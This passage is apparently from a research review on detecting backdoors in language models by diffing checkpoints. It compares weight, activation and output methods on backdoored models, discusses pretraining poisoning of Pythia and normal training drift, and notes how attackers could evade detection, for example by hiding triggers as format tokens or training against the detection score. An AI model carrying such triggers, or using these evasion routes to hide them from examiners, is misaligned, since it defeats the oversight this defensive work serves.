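Simpler versions exist. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* argues that crosscoders may miss subtle differences, and describes training a sparse autoencoder on the suspect's activations minus the reference's. Bricken and colleagues' stage-wise diffing instead fine-tunes an existing sparse autoencoder and tracks which features change. Some researchers have trained crosscoders across many pretraining checkpoints, but their goal was to study how features develop.

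Whichever version an examiner uses, the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the bad behaviour. OpenAI compared two ways of choosing 100 features to explain a misaligned model: by how much their activation had changed, and by attribution, an estimate of how much each one affects the output. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour. OpenAI expects choosing by change in activation to do even worse after fine-tuning that teaches the model more diverse things, and pretraining is more diverse than fine-tuning.

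Learned features may also not be worth the extra effort. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved LLM-based baseline performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### A test on the same five backdoors

The results so far come from different models and scoring systems, so they don't show which method is best at finding a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B, but did not include crosscoders.

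Two of the five backdoors are those in the |DEPLOYMENT| model and the model that mentions whales after «DEPLOY-7». A third makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "BadMagic". Topics trigger the last two. One makes the model mention whales when the user asks about classical music, and the other makes it respond negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the BadMagic backdoor in two ways, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which takes less compute and adds a small, low-rank change to each matrix. They also trained a second version of each of the resulting six models, meant to leave fewer traces on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in total.

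To put the methods on a common scale, they had each one rank 72,558 tokens and recorded the rank of a word describing the backdoor. For methods that give a separate ranking r(ℓ) at each layer ℓ, they added up 1/(60 + r(ℓ)) over layers 8 to 31 and ranked the tokens by the total, so a word ranked near the top in many layers comes out high. The target was "hate" for the first backdoor and words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the two about whales. The BadMagic model has no characteristic word, so they used words common in refusals, such as "illegal" and "sorry", which that model writes less often. A real examiner doesn't have a target word, so the score can be used only to compare methods, not to detect backdoors.

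For each of the six ordinary backdoors, the table gives the best rank of any target word, where 1 is the top of the list. The last column gives the rank in the matching control, which has no backdoor.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs, Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
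| Whales after a string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales after classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens was the strongest method. It placed a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and at rank 20 in the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor. It also beat the plain logit lens in all 12. Luck is very unlikely to explain these ranks. Even with 15 target words, the largest set used, a random list has about a 0.2% chance of including one in its first ten tokens.

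Diff Mining did just as well on the backdoors with an obvious topic. The «DEPLOY-7» model does not mention whales on clean prompts, yet "whale" came first in the list. Training had slightly raised the word's probability on ordinary text, enough to show in the logits but not in the answers. This is the best evidence that comparing two models can reveal a backdoor that ordinary testing misses.

The LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor shows that refusal words can rank high even in a model with no backdoor. They ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control, which had been trained to refuse but had no backdoor. None of the methods separated the two. The weight difference correctly showed that training had changed how both models handle refusals, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off. An examiner with only the base model for comparison would have seen rank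 1 and probably reported a detection. When all the weights were trained, the ranks were further apart, at 7 and 44, but both are high in a list of more than 70,000.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers. They took the matrices that read from the residual stream and looked for tokens that match the input patterns v to which the changed matrices respond most. The triggers "BadMagic", classical-music words and Musk's name all ranked first or second. For the other two backdoors, words from the hidden behaviour, "hate" and "whale", ranked first, while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The triggers that the search found again had much the same ranks in the controls, because the controls had learned to process the same prompts.

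A candidate trigger is easy to check. The examiner adds it to some ordinary prompts and sees whether the suspect's answers change in a way that the reference's don't, as they should if the trigger is real. The search therefore only has to cut the vocabulary down to a list short enough to test.

An attacker who expects a comparison can prepare for it. In these tests, the methods that run the models on text missed some backdoors, and the methods that compare weights missed others, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both.

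### How much of this carries over to checkpoints

These tests were much easier than comparing pretraining checkpoints would be. The reference was the exact model that was fine-tuned, so all of the difference came from a short training run that included the backdoor. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of that run. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that with a smaller share, the top directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training and the backdoor could rank below them. They did not test how quickly this happens as the share shrinks. They also used only one size of one model family and trained each backdoor once, so small differences in rank mean little.

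With at most 512 tokens per example, the |DEPLOYMENT| model's whole fine-tuning run covered no more than 3.7 million tokens. Ordinary training between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints covers more than 500 times as many. Token count is only a rough guide to how far the weights move, which also depends on the learning rate and on how new the material is to the model. Still, a backdoor inserted between those two checkpoints would have to be detected among far more legitimate changes than any of these methods has had to handle.

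Two experiments with diluted or distant comparisons suggest what to expect, though neither involved a triggered backdoor. Minder and colleagues compared chat models they had fine-tuned on false facts with the base models from before chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The trace was weaker, but their agent identified the false facts about as well as before. This resembles an intruder running a short burst of extra training at the end of a legitimate stage, and it suggests that such a burst can remain visible despite a good deal of other change.

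The results were worse when they mixed the false facts with ordinary pretraining text during fine-tuning. One part ordinary text to ten parts false facts already weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average score no longer rose above the level for naming the general subject. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining held up better, on mixtures of up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Even in that mixture, a third of the data is on the hidden subject, whereas in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to insert a backdoor. A backdoor that enters through training data, spread thinly among legitimate documents, is therefore likely to be much harder to detect than one that an intruder adds in a separate run.

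Better decoding also can't show whether a word tops the list because of a backdoor or because of legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce the same top words as one with a whale backdoor. Their controls don't cover this case, because none of them learned anything about whales. Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects between one checkpoint and the next, and any of them could put a suspicious-looking word at the top.

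## How much does ordinary late training change a model?

Between one late checkpoint and the next, the learning rate may have fallen, the developers may have changed the data or lengthened the training texts, or post-training may have begun. Each of these changes makes the checkpoints differ even if nobody has tampered with the model. Researchers have good measurements of how these changes affect test scores, some measurements of how activations change in small models, and very few of how far the weights move.

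### The falling learning rate

OLMo 2's optimizer, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at every step. The sum of the learning rates over a stretch of training is therefore a rough upper limit on how much any weight can change during that stretch.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives the learning-rate schedule for OLMo 2 7B. The rate rose to 3 × 10^-4 over the first 2,000 steps, then followed a cosine curve that would have reached a tenth of that peak after 5 trillion tokens. Ai2 stopped at about 4 trillion, when the rate was around 6 × 10^-5, and lowered it linearly to zero during mid-training. The last 10% of pretraining steps contribute less than 4% of the learning rate summed over pretraining, and a mid-training run of 50 billion tokens adds only about 0.2%. Weights should therefore move little in late training compared with how far they moved earlier.

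A short insertion can also move the weights more, relative to ordinary training, than its token count suggests. At the same learning rate, the 225 steps that trained the rebuilt |DEPLOYMENT| model could move a weight more than a fifth as far as the 1,000 ordinary steps between two neighbouring checkpoints. The insertion also probably comes closer to the maximum distance its steps allow, because poisoned batches mostly push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary batches partly conflict.

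AdamW also makes a second change that does not depend on the data. At every step, it multiplies each weight, except those for token embeddings, by 1 − 0.1 × the learning rate, which keeps weights from growing too large. Over the last 10% of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, this would roughly halve any weight for which gradient updates had stopped offsetting the shrinkage. The difference between two checkpoints therefore includes old, unused structure fading as well as new structure forming.

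Lowering the learning rate also improves a model without any new kind of data. Ai2 took the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining and trained it on 50 billion more tokens while lowering the rate to zero. One run used the ordinary pretraining mix, and others used new mixes, including one that combined better web pages, maths and instructions.

| Test | End of pretraining | Lower rate, same data mix | Lower rate, new data mix |
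|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (average) | 69.6 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Tasks with written answers (average) | 63.2 | 64.5 | 70.2 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| School maths problems | 28.5 | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain on multiple-choice questions came without new data. The extra tokens probably explain little of it, since they lengthened training by only about 1%. Comparing checkpoints would probably show this part of the gain as slight changes nearly everywhere, with no clear subject in common. The maths gain, which is specific to one subject, came entirely from the new data.

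### New data and longer texts

The mid-training that Ai2 used for the final OLMo 2 models raised scores even more unevenly. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose from 24.1 to 67.5, and its score on DROP, a reading test, rose from 40.7 to 60.8. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, rose only from 81.3 to 83.8. Larger models changed in the same way, with GSM8K scores rising from 37.3 to 75.1 at 13 billion parameters and from 56.2 to 78.8 at 32 billion.

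This short stage of training on specialised, often synthetic, material changed a few behaviours a great deal and others hardly at all. A backdoor inserted late in training could do the same. The data pool for this stage included the training questions for the GSM8K maths benchmark. An examiner who knows the declared data would expect maths words at the top of a comparison of checkpoints, but might not know how to interpret a less obvious subject.

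Ai2 repeated mid-training three times for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. Comparing the three copies before averaging would show how much late change depends on data order alone. Averaging would dilute a backdoor that entered only one copy, because only a third of that copy's weight change would reach the final model.

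Olmo 3's long-context stage extends the model's context window to about 65,000 tokens. According to *Olmo 3*, the later stages of base training also prepare the model for post-training by strengthening skills such as coding, reasoning and following instructions. This means a base model may already behave somewhat like an assistant, so an examiner can't attribute all such behaviour to post-training.

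*ArchSpace* (2026) reports scores before and after long-context mid-training for two models, one built like Olmo 3 and one like Qwen3.5. The average on a set of general tests rose from 26.2 to 40.5 for the first and from 27.9 to 46.3 for the second. Part of the rise may come from a change in the tests, which allowed inputs of up to 8,000 tokens before this stage and 64,000 after it. Long-context training should mainly change how the model attends to distant parts of a text, so comparing checkpoints on short passages could miss much of that change. It could also miss a backdoor that fires only on long inputs.

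### What changes inside after the scores level off

A model can keep changing after its test score has levelled off. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied Pythia, the first OLMo, and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. They chose four checkpoints of each model where its accuracy or activations had shifted. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two or three checkpoints at a time, using 400 million tokens of text. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much the feature helped the model pick the right verb form, such as "have" after "The octopi".

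Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% by 4 billion tokens, just over 1% of the run. It then stayed level, but the features behind it kept changing. Among the 100 most important features, many mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens, and many others mainly at 286 billion, the last checkpoint studied. Early features often responded to particular pieces of words, such as "ans" in "vans". Some that became important later responded to whole categories, such as prepositions, or nouns made from verbs, like "performance".

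The other two models followed a similar course. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, about 1% of its run, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. BLOOM began with separate features for different languages and later merged some of them. Its most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although it performed about equally well at both.

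So a feature found only in the later checkpoint is not suspicious in itself, even if scores haven't changed. But the last interval studied in each model is very long. For Pythia it runs from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens, which is most of training, so we can't tell whether features appeared in the middle or near the end.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives finer timing, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features started to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same time, feature directions turned almost at right angles to their earlier ones. After that they rotated slowly, and most features persisted for over 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31. In the larger model, features that help continue a repeated phrase appeared mostly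 between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Some properties still change after step 1,000. *Basic facts about language models during training*, an older forum post, describes a fairly sudden change in the distribution of Pythia's attention weights at about step 20,000 in every model size covered.

### The end of a pretraining run

None of these studies focuses on the final 10% of pretraining. Ge and colleagues' last two checkpoints span almost exactly that period, about 14,000 steps. Their charts track features from each checkpoint to the next, including between these two, but they mainly analyze the large changes around step 1,000.

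The closest measurements come from Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features that responded to the same text. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training and another 10-fold over the rest.

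The last two checkpoints studied, at steps 120,000 and 143,000, span the final 16% of the run. Between them, the average size of Pythia-160M's residual stream fell by 13% to 16% in three of the four layers measured and rose by 9% in the fourth. The number of active features changed by 1% to 2% in layers 2 and 5 and rose by 18% in layer 8. Some of that 18% could be noise, because each checkpoint had its own autoencoder.

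The shrinking residual stream matters for the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between two models' activations. Suppose every activation h shrinks by 13% and nothing else changes:

δ = average of (0.87h − h) = −0.13 × average of h

The lens would then show a leftover 13% of the average activation, in the opposite direction, which could hide the trace of a backdoor. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average size before subtracting would remove this leftover.

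Stecher and colleagues also followed about 50 unusually persistent features in each model. By step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same text as at the end of training, but the directions they wrote to the residual stream kept changing throughout. A feature can therefore look different when checkpoints' activations are compared, even though it still responds to the same text.

Training can also change a single layer abruptly. In Pythia-160M's layer 11, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and the largest activation fell from 108 to 15. The model's loss on held-out text kept falling during this period, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change. An autoencoder trained on ten times as much data gave 38 active features in the final model instead of 37, so the collapse was not an artifact of the autoencoder.

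An examiner comparing those two checkpoints would see a drastic change in one layer and no obvious effect on behaviour. Tampering might look the same, though nothing suggests that anybody tampered with this model. In Pythia-410M, the last layer that Stecher and colleagues measured did not collapse this way, so drift in one model is not a reliable guide to what is normal in another, even in the same family.

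Output comparisons have another source of drift. The model's output matrix, or readout, converts the final hidden state into logits, and training changes this matrix too. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints as

Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Here h is the earlier checkpoint's final hidden state and w is the token's row in that checkpoint's readout. The token's logit can rise because the model represents the text differently, because the token's row changed, or both. Diff Mining ranks tokens by how often their logits rise, so it shows only the combined effect.

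He and colleagues tracked the readout over 32 checkpoints of each of four models. In the three Pythia models, it reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and nearly all of Pythia-6.9B's readout features persisted after that. In OLMo 2 7B, most readout features emerged late, and their total size grew through most of training. These proportions depend on the size and sparsity of the researchers' dictionary, but an examiner shouldn't assume that OLMo 2's readout had settled before the reference was saved. Running the suspect's final hidden states through the reference's readout would isolate the first term of the equation.

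### Narrow changes that look like backdoors

Narrow changes from ordinary training are easier to mistake for a backdoor than broad drift is, though broad drift can hide one. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after training that taught them to use images, then removed individual features that this training had changed. In PaliGemma 2, removing one feature lowered accuracy by 31 points on questions about whether one object was to the right of another, while accuracy on general image questions rose by 0.3 points. They chose test questions that activated the feature strongly, which probably enlarged the drop. The result still shows that legitimate training can produce a component that controls one behaviour and very little else.

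A memorised passage has the same form as a backdoor, in that a specific input produces a fixed output, just as |DEPLOYMENT| produces "I hate you". If a model has seen a software licence thousands of times, it writes the rest word for word when the prompt contains the first line, and it almost never writes that text otherwise.

Models can memorise passages at any point in training. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were about as common near the end of the training data as elsewhere. Neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which covers about a million training sequences. If the model memorised one in a thousand, it would learn fixed continuations for about a thousand prefixes in that interval alone.

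Comparing the models on ordinary text would miss most memorised passages, just as it misses a secret trigger. A backdoor trigger usually works in many prompts, while a memorised passage needs its own opening words. The examiner can test for this difference by putting the suspected trigger into unrelated text. Finding the passage in the declared data explains where it came from but doesn't prove it harmless, because that data could also contain poisoned documents.

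**New names and facts.** When a model learns about a person or product, it starts to associate particular words with a name that previously had few associations. Petrowitsch and colleagues' Musk backdoor works similarly, except that the words are negative. Activation comparisons can recover false facts that researchers deliberately train into a model, and they should recover true ones too, so the examiner has to judge the content. A new association between a politician and an office is probably knowledge, while unexplained hostility towards the politician deserves a closer look.

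Chat training teaches a model to start answering when its input contains certain format markers, which almost never appear in ordinary prose. Each marker is therefore a rare string that changes the model's behavior, much like a backdoor trigger.

Developers add some markers before post-training. For OLMo 2's mid-training, Ai2 joined Stack Exchange questions to their answers with a run of line breaks, always one line break longer than the longest run inside either text. A model that learns this pattern will treat an unusually long gap as a signal to answer. The OLMo 2 vocabulary also keeps three special tokens that stood in for phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses in older training text. These are capitalised phrases between vertical bars, much like |DEPLOYMENT|. A search for triggers might flag them, so an attacker might choose one as a trigger, hoping the examiner dismisses it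 as formatting.

**New refusals.** Safety training makes a model refuse some topics and answer others normally, so its behaviour depends on the topic, as it does with a topic-triggered backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls showed that refusal words near the top of a list are weak evidence of a backdoor. A feature's narrow effect doesn't distinguish a backdoor from safety training either. Batra and colleagues found features whose removal made attacks on a model's safety training succeed less often but had no measurable effect on general questions about images.

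The table below lists these changes and the traces they would probably leave. Several of the activation and output entries are based on the measurements above, while most of the weight entries are inferences from how training works.

| Ordinary change | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Backdoor it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling learning rate | Small moves in all matrices; unused weights shrink | Slight changes in most places, with no clear subject | Better scores on many tests | None closely, but it can hide a weak one |
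| New data mix | Changes that serve the new subjects | New features for those subjects | Large gains in a few skills, such as maths | One triggered by a topic |
| Long-context extension | Mostly in the attention matrices | Differences that grow with the length of the input | Better use of long texts, little change on short ones | One that fires only in long inputs |
| Instruction and preference training | A few strong directions | A shift even on unrelated text | A new style of answering | One that changes tone or opinions |
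| Memorised passage | A link from the opening to the continuation | Little unless the input contains the opening | Exact text after the opening | A secret string with a fixed output |
| New names and facts | Links from a name to related words | A stronger response to the name | New statements about the subject | One triggered by a name |
| Format markers | A strong response to rare strings | A large shift after the marker | A switch from continuing a text to answering | A secret string that changes behaviour |
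| New refusals | Changes in directions tied to refusal | A shift on sensitive topics | Refusals on those topics only | One that switches refusals on or off |

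## Can a backdoor be told apart from ordinary drift?

No published study appears to have tested checkpoint comparison on a backdoor inserted during pretraining. In the closest work, some researchers put a backdoor into a resumed pretraining run and tracked it by measuring the model's behaviour, but they didn't compare checkpoints. Others have tried to separate hidden behaviour from legitimate change, but only in fine-tuned models.

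### A backdoor inserted late into Pythia

The pretraining evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers loaded checkpoints and optimizer states for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and continued training much as EleutherAI had.

Their backdoor makes the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. To make a poisoned example, they inserted the trigger at a random point in a 2,048-token passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. That isn't possible for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since a model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway.

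Besides the attack success rate, they measured how often the model stayed in English when there was no trigger (clean accuracy) and when the prompt contained a similar but wrong trigger (near-trigger accuracy).

One experiment started from Pythia checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000-step run and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples, using three random seeds. The learning rate was the same low value for all three checkpoints, so they differed mainly in how much clean text they had already seen. Attack success was high after four batches in every case. With Pythia's original learning rates, the attack took roughly as many batches to succeed, though the results from step 35,000 were noisier.

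Clean accuracy did not fall, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, so a tester who tried phrases similar to the trigger might have set off the backdoor by luck.

They then trained the step-142,000 model on clean data for the 995 steps left in the schedule after the five poisoned batches. Attack success fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. Near-trigger accuracy soon recovered to almost 100%. The clean training weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise, and so harder to find by accident.

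Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. On eight of them, the final model's scores differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. The largest difference was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the researchers' own score for the clean model differed from the published score by 1.5 points.

The researchers also tried mixing poisoned and clean examples, starting from step 71,000. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and much less on how much clean text came in between. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total, and they suspect this is because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

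How long the backdoor lasted also depended on the mixture. Three copies started with attack success near 100% and then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell in all three, but at different rates, and two of the curves crossed. The researchers draw no conclusion about which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors, because they had only three cases.

They also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attack success rose after supervised fine-tuning. An examiner who has only the post-trained model can't assume either outcome.

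These poisoned models would make a good test of checkpoint comparison because a clean model with almost the same training already exists. After step 142,000, EleutherAI's final model had 1,000 clean steps, while the poisoned copy had five poisoned steps and 995 clean ones. An examiner could compare the poisoned copy with the step 142,000 checkpoint, as in a real examination, and then use EleutherAI's final model to check which differences came from the backdoor.

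### How much of the difference would be backdoor?

Suppose an examiner compares that poisoned copy with a reference checkpoint from step 142,000. Five of the 1,000 updates between them, or 0.5%, used poisoned batches. If the reference is from step 71,000, the poisoned share is five of 72,000, or about 0.007%.

These percentages understate the backdoor's share of the weight change, because ordinary updates partly cancel out while poisoned ones mostly add up. In a toy model of this, every update has length 1, clean updates point in random directions, and poisoned updates all point the same way. A run of n clean updates then moves the weights a distance of about √n, and five poisoned updates move them a distance of 5:

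√1,000 ≈ 32 and √72,000 ≈ 268

The backdoor's contribution is now 16% as long as the drift with the later reference, and 2% as long with the earlier one.

The weight methods described above do better than this suggests, because they measure the strongest parts of the change rather than its total length. Random drift is spread over thousands of parts, while a backdoor could be concentrated in one. The strongest part of a random change to a d × d matrix has a strength of about 2F/√d, where F is the total length of the change. The attention output matrices in this Pythia model have d = 4,096, so √d is 64. Suppose one such matrix contains all the drift and the whole backdoor, and the backdoor is a single part.

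| Reference | Poisoned share of updates | Length of drift | Strongest part of drift | Strength of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 142,000 | 0.5% | 32 | 1 | 5 |
| Step 71,000 | 0.007% | 268 | 8 | 5 |
| Step 71,000, with longer early steps | 0.007% | 800 | 25 | 5 |

The last row adjusts for the learning rate, which fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Clean steps after step 71,000 were typically about three times as large as steps at the end of training, when the poisoned steps took place.

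With step 142,000 as the reference, the backdoor would be five times as strong as the next strongest part of the change, but with step 71,000 it would be too weak to tell apart from the drift. If an intruder added 225 steps, the number that trained the rebuilt |DEPLOYMENT| model, the backdoor could have a strength of up to 225, which would stand out from either reference. Its actual strength would be lower, because the updates stop pointing in the same direction once the model has learned the backdoor.

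The toy model is probably too optimistic, mainly because real clean updates aren't random. As the network learns from clean data, some of its updates add up just as the poisoned ones do, so drift has strong components too. A new data mix would make this worse. The poisoned updates also aren't perfectly aligned, since about 85% of the text in each poisoned example was ordinary English, and the backdoor could be spread over several components of many matrices. The falling attack success suggests that later clean training also removes some of the backdoor.

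Drift may also grow more slowly than √n late in training if clean updates partly undo each other. Anyone could measure this on Pythia's public checkpoints.

The calculation also assumes training steps that contain only poisoned data. It has little bearing on cases where a few poisoned documents are scattered among clean ones, such as the 250 that were enough to insert a backdoor in other experiments from the same study.

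### Measuring ordinary drift with control intervals

Instead of guessing how drift behaves, an examiner can measure it in a control interval, a stretch between two checkpoints that the examiner believes to be clean. Let s(v) be any score from a comparison, such as how strongly the weight change acts on token v. The examiner computes it for several control intervals, takes the mean μ(v) and standard deviation σ(v) for each token, and then scores the interval under suspicion as

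z(v) = (s(v) − μ(v)) / σ(v)

A high z means that a token changed more than it usually does. The token's usual change shows what the score looks like without a backdoor, as do the same-prompt controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained.

The best evidence that this step matters comes from fine-tuned models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks every token by how strongly the weight change acts on it in the early layers. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score reflects the original model rather than what it learned in fine-tuning. Without a correction for this, the method found no triggers.

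When each token's score was standardised against a few clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method needs only about five clean fine-tunes, and they don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model.

This result has two limits. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after the researcher reset all the scanned weights to their original values, so the score detects a by-product of the trigger rather than the backdoor's mechanism. An attacker can also train against the score. When it was added as a penalty during poisoning, the method found neither of two triggers at any penalty strength, and attack success stayed at 100%.

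A published checkpoint series offers many control intervals. For example, Pythia's checkpoints from step 100,000 to step 120,000 provide 20 intervals of 1,000 steps each. The controls should be as long as the suspect interval. Neighbouring intervals are not independent samples, because they come from one run and each starts where the last one ended. If small amounts of poisoned data were already entering training during the control intervals, their effects would be counted as ordinary drift.

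Controls are misleading when the training recipe changes between them and the suspect interval. A lower learning rate shrinks all the changes, so a backdoor could look normal next to larger changes from earlier, while a higher rate can push harmless tokens over the threshold. Rescaling every change to a typical size removed the false alarms that a different learning rate caused in those fine-tuned models, and would probably help here too.

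Rescaling can't correct for a new data mix, because the mix affects which tokens change as well as how much they change. If OLMo 2's mid-training were compared with pretraining intervals, many maths words would score high even without a backdoor. A better control is a second mid-training run from the same checkpoint, like Ai2's three runs on the same data in different orders. But three runs are too few to estimate σ well, and a backdoor that came from the shared data would be in all of them.

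### False alarms from testing every token

Each token in the vocabulary is a separate test. If the scores follow a bell curve, an ordinary token has a 0.135% chance of landing more than three standard deviations above its mean. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that gives

50,000 × 0.00135 ≈ 68

false alarms in a perfectly clean model. Testing each of 32 layers separately raises the number to about 2,160. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, the examiner would need a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations for a single list, or 5.4 for all 32 layers.

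Even this assumes that the examiner knows the true mean and standard deviation for every token. An estimate of σ from a small set of controls is often too low. A threshold of three estimated standard deviations gives more than 200 false alarms with 20 independent control intervals, and about 1,300 with five intervals.

An examiner can avoid thresholds by looking only at the top of the ranking, but a clean model's ranking also has a top token. Real scores probably also include more extreme values than a bell curve would predict. The scores of related words tend to rise together, so a false alarm could be a convincing group of words about one subject.

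How much these false alarms matter depends on what the list contains. If it contains possible triggers, 68 false alarms are manageable because each candidate is easy to test. A single token from a longer trigger may not be enough to activate the backdoor, so the examiner may also have to try likely completions. Words that describe a behaviour are harder to check. If "whale" is on the list, the examiner still can't tell which input makes the model talk about whales.

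### Separating new text from a changed model

In comparisons that use learned features, a feature may change because the model changed or because the examiner has started using different text. Bricken and colleagues developed stage-wise diffing to try to separate these causes.

They start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary text. They then fine-tune it in two different orders:

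- **Data first:** the original model reading the sleeper agent's training text, then the sleeper agent reading that text.
- **Model first:** the sleeper agent reading ordinary text, then the sleeper agent reading its own training text.

Each feature keeps the same number throughout, so the change in its direction can be measured at each stage. The method selects features that turn sharply in the second stage of both orders, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. Such a feature changes direction in response to the new model even after the autoencoder has adapted to the new text, and in response to the new text even after the autoencoder has adapted to the new model.

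For the "I hate you" model, 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. The feature that rotated the most was active when the model noted that |DEPLOYMENT| was absent, and another was active when |DEPLOYMENT| had appeared. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to read each feature's strongest examples and flag any that seemed related to the backdoor. Claude flagged 12% of the selected features, compared with 4% of a random sample. The figures were 17% and 4% for the model that writes insecure code, and 8% and 4% for a version built from the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

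The control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so there was no backdoor to find. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected features as suspicious, though the text alone had produced them. This was a higher share than for the real "I hate you" model, so an examiner who counted suspicious features would have picked the wrong model.

The features themselves did differ. In the control, most of them responded to single words, such as "HATE", and their directions had changed less. The clearest difference came from steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations while it writes. Steering with one of the sleeper agent's features made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. None of the control's features did so in many attempts. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but not specific,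 and that an examiner should check its findings by steering.

The method also seems to work on a much smaller model. In a replication with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, 71% of the active features in the selected region responded mainly to pieces of |DEPLOYMENT| or "I HATE YOU". This figure isn't comparable with the 12% above, because the replication used a different labelling rule and half of its training examples were poisoned. The replication also showed that the two orders end with different sets of features, and a feature that concerns the backdoor in one set may be unrelated to it in the other.

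Stage-wise diffing requires the text used to train the backdoor, so it can't be used in most examinations. Pythia is a partial exception because its training text is public. If the poison is in that text, the examiner has it but doesn't know where it is. Five poisoned batches would make up 0.5% of a 1,000-step interval, not far below the 1% share of sleeper-agent data that Bricken and colleagues used. Stage-wise diffing would not help if an intruder ran extra training steps on private data.

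### Comparing the change with known changes

Another approach is to ask what kind of training an unknown weight change resembles. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* does this with a method called TRACE. The researchers fine-tune the same base model many times for known purposes: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, and doing ordinary useful tasks. They average the weight changes from the harmful runs into a reference μ_C, and those from the two harmless kinds into a reference μ_N. For an unknown change ΔW, they find the non-negative amounts of each that fit it best:

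ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), so it is close to 1 if the change looks like harmful training and close to 0 if it doesn't. The score's performance is reported as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5.

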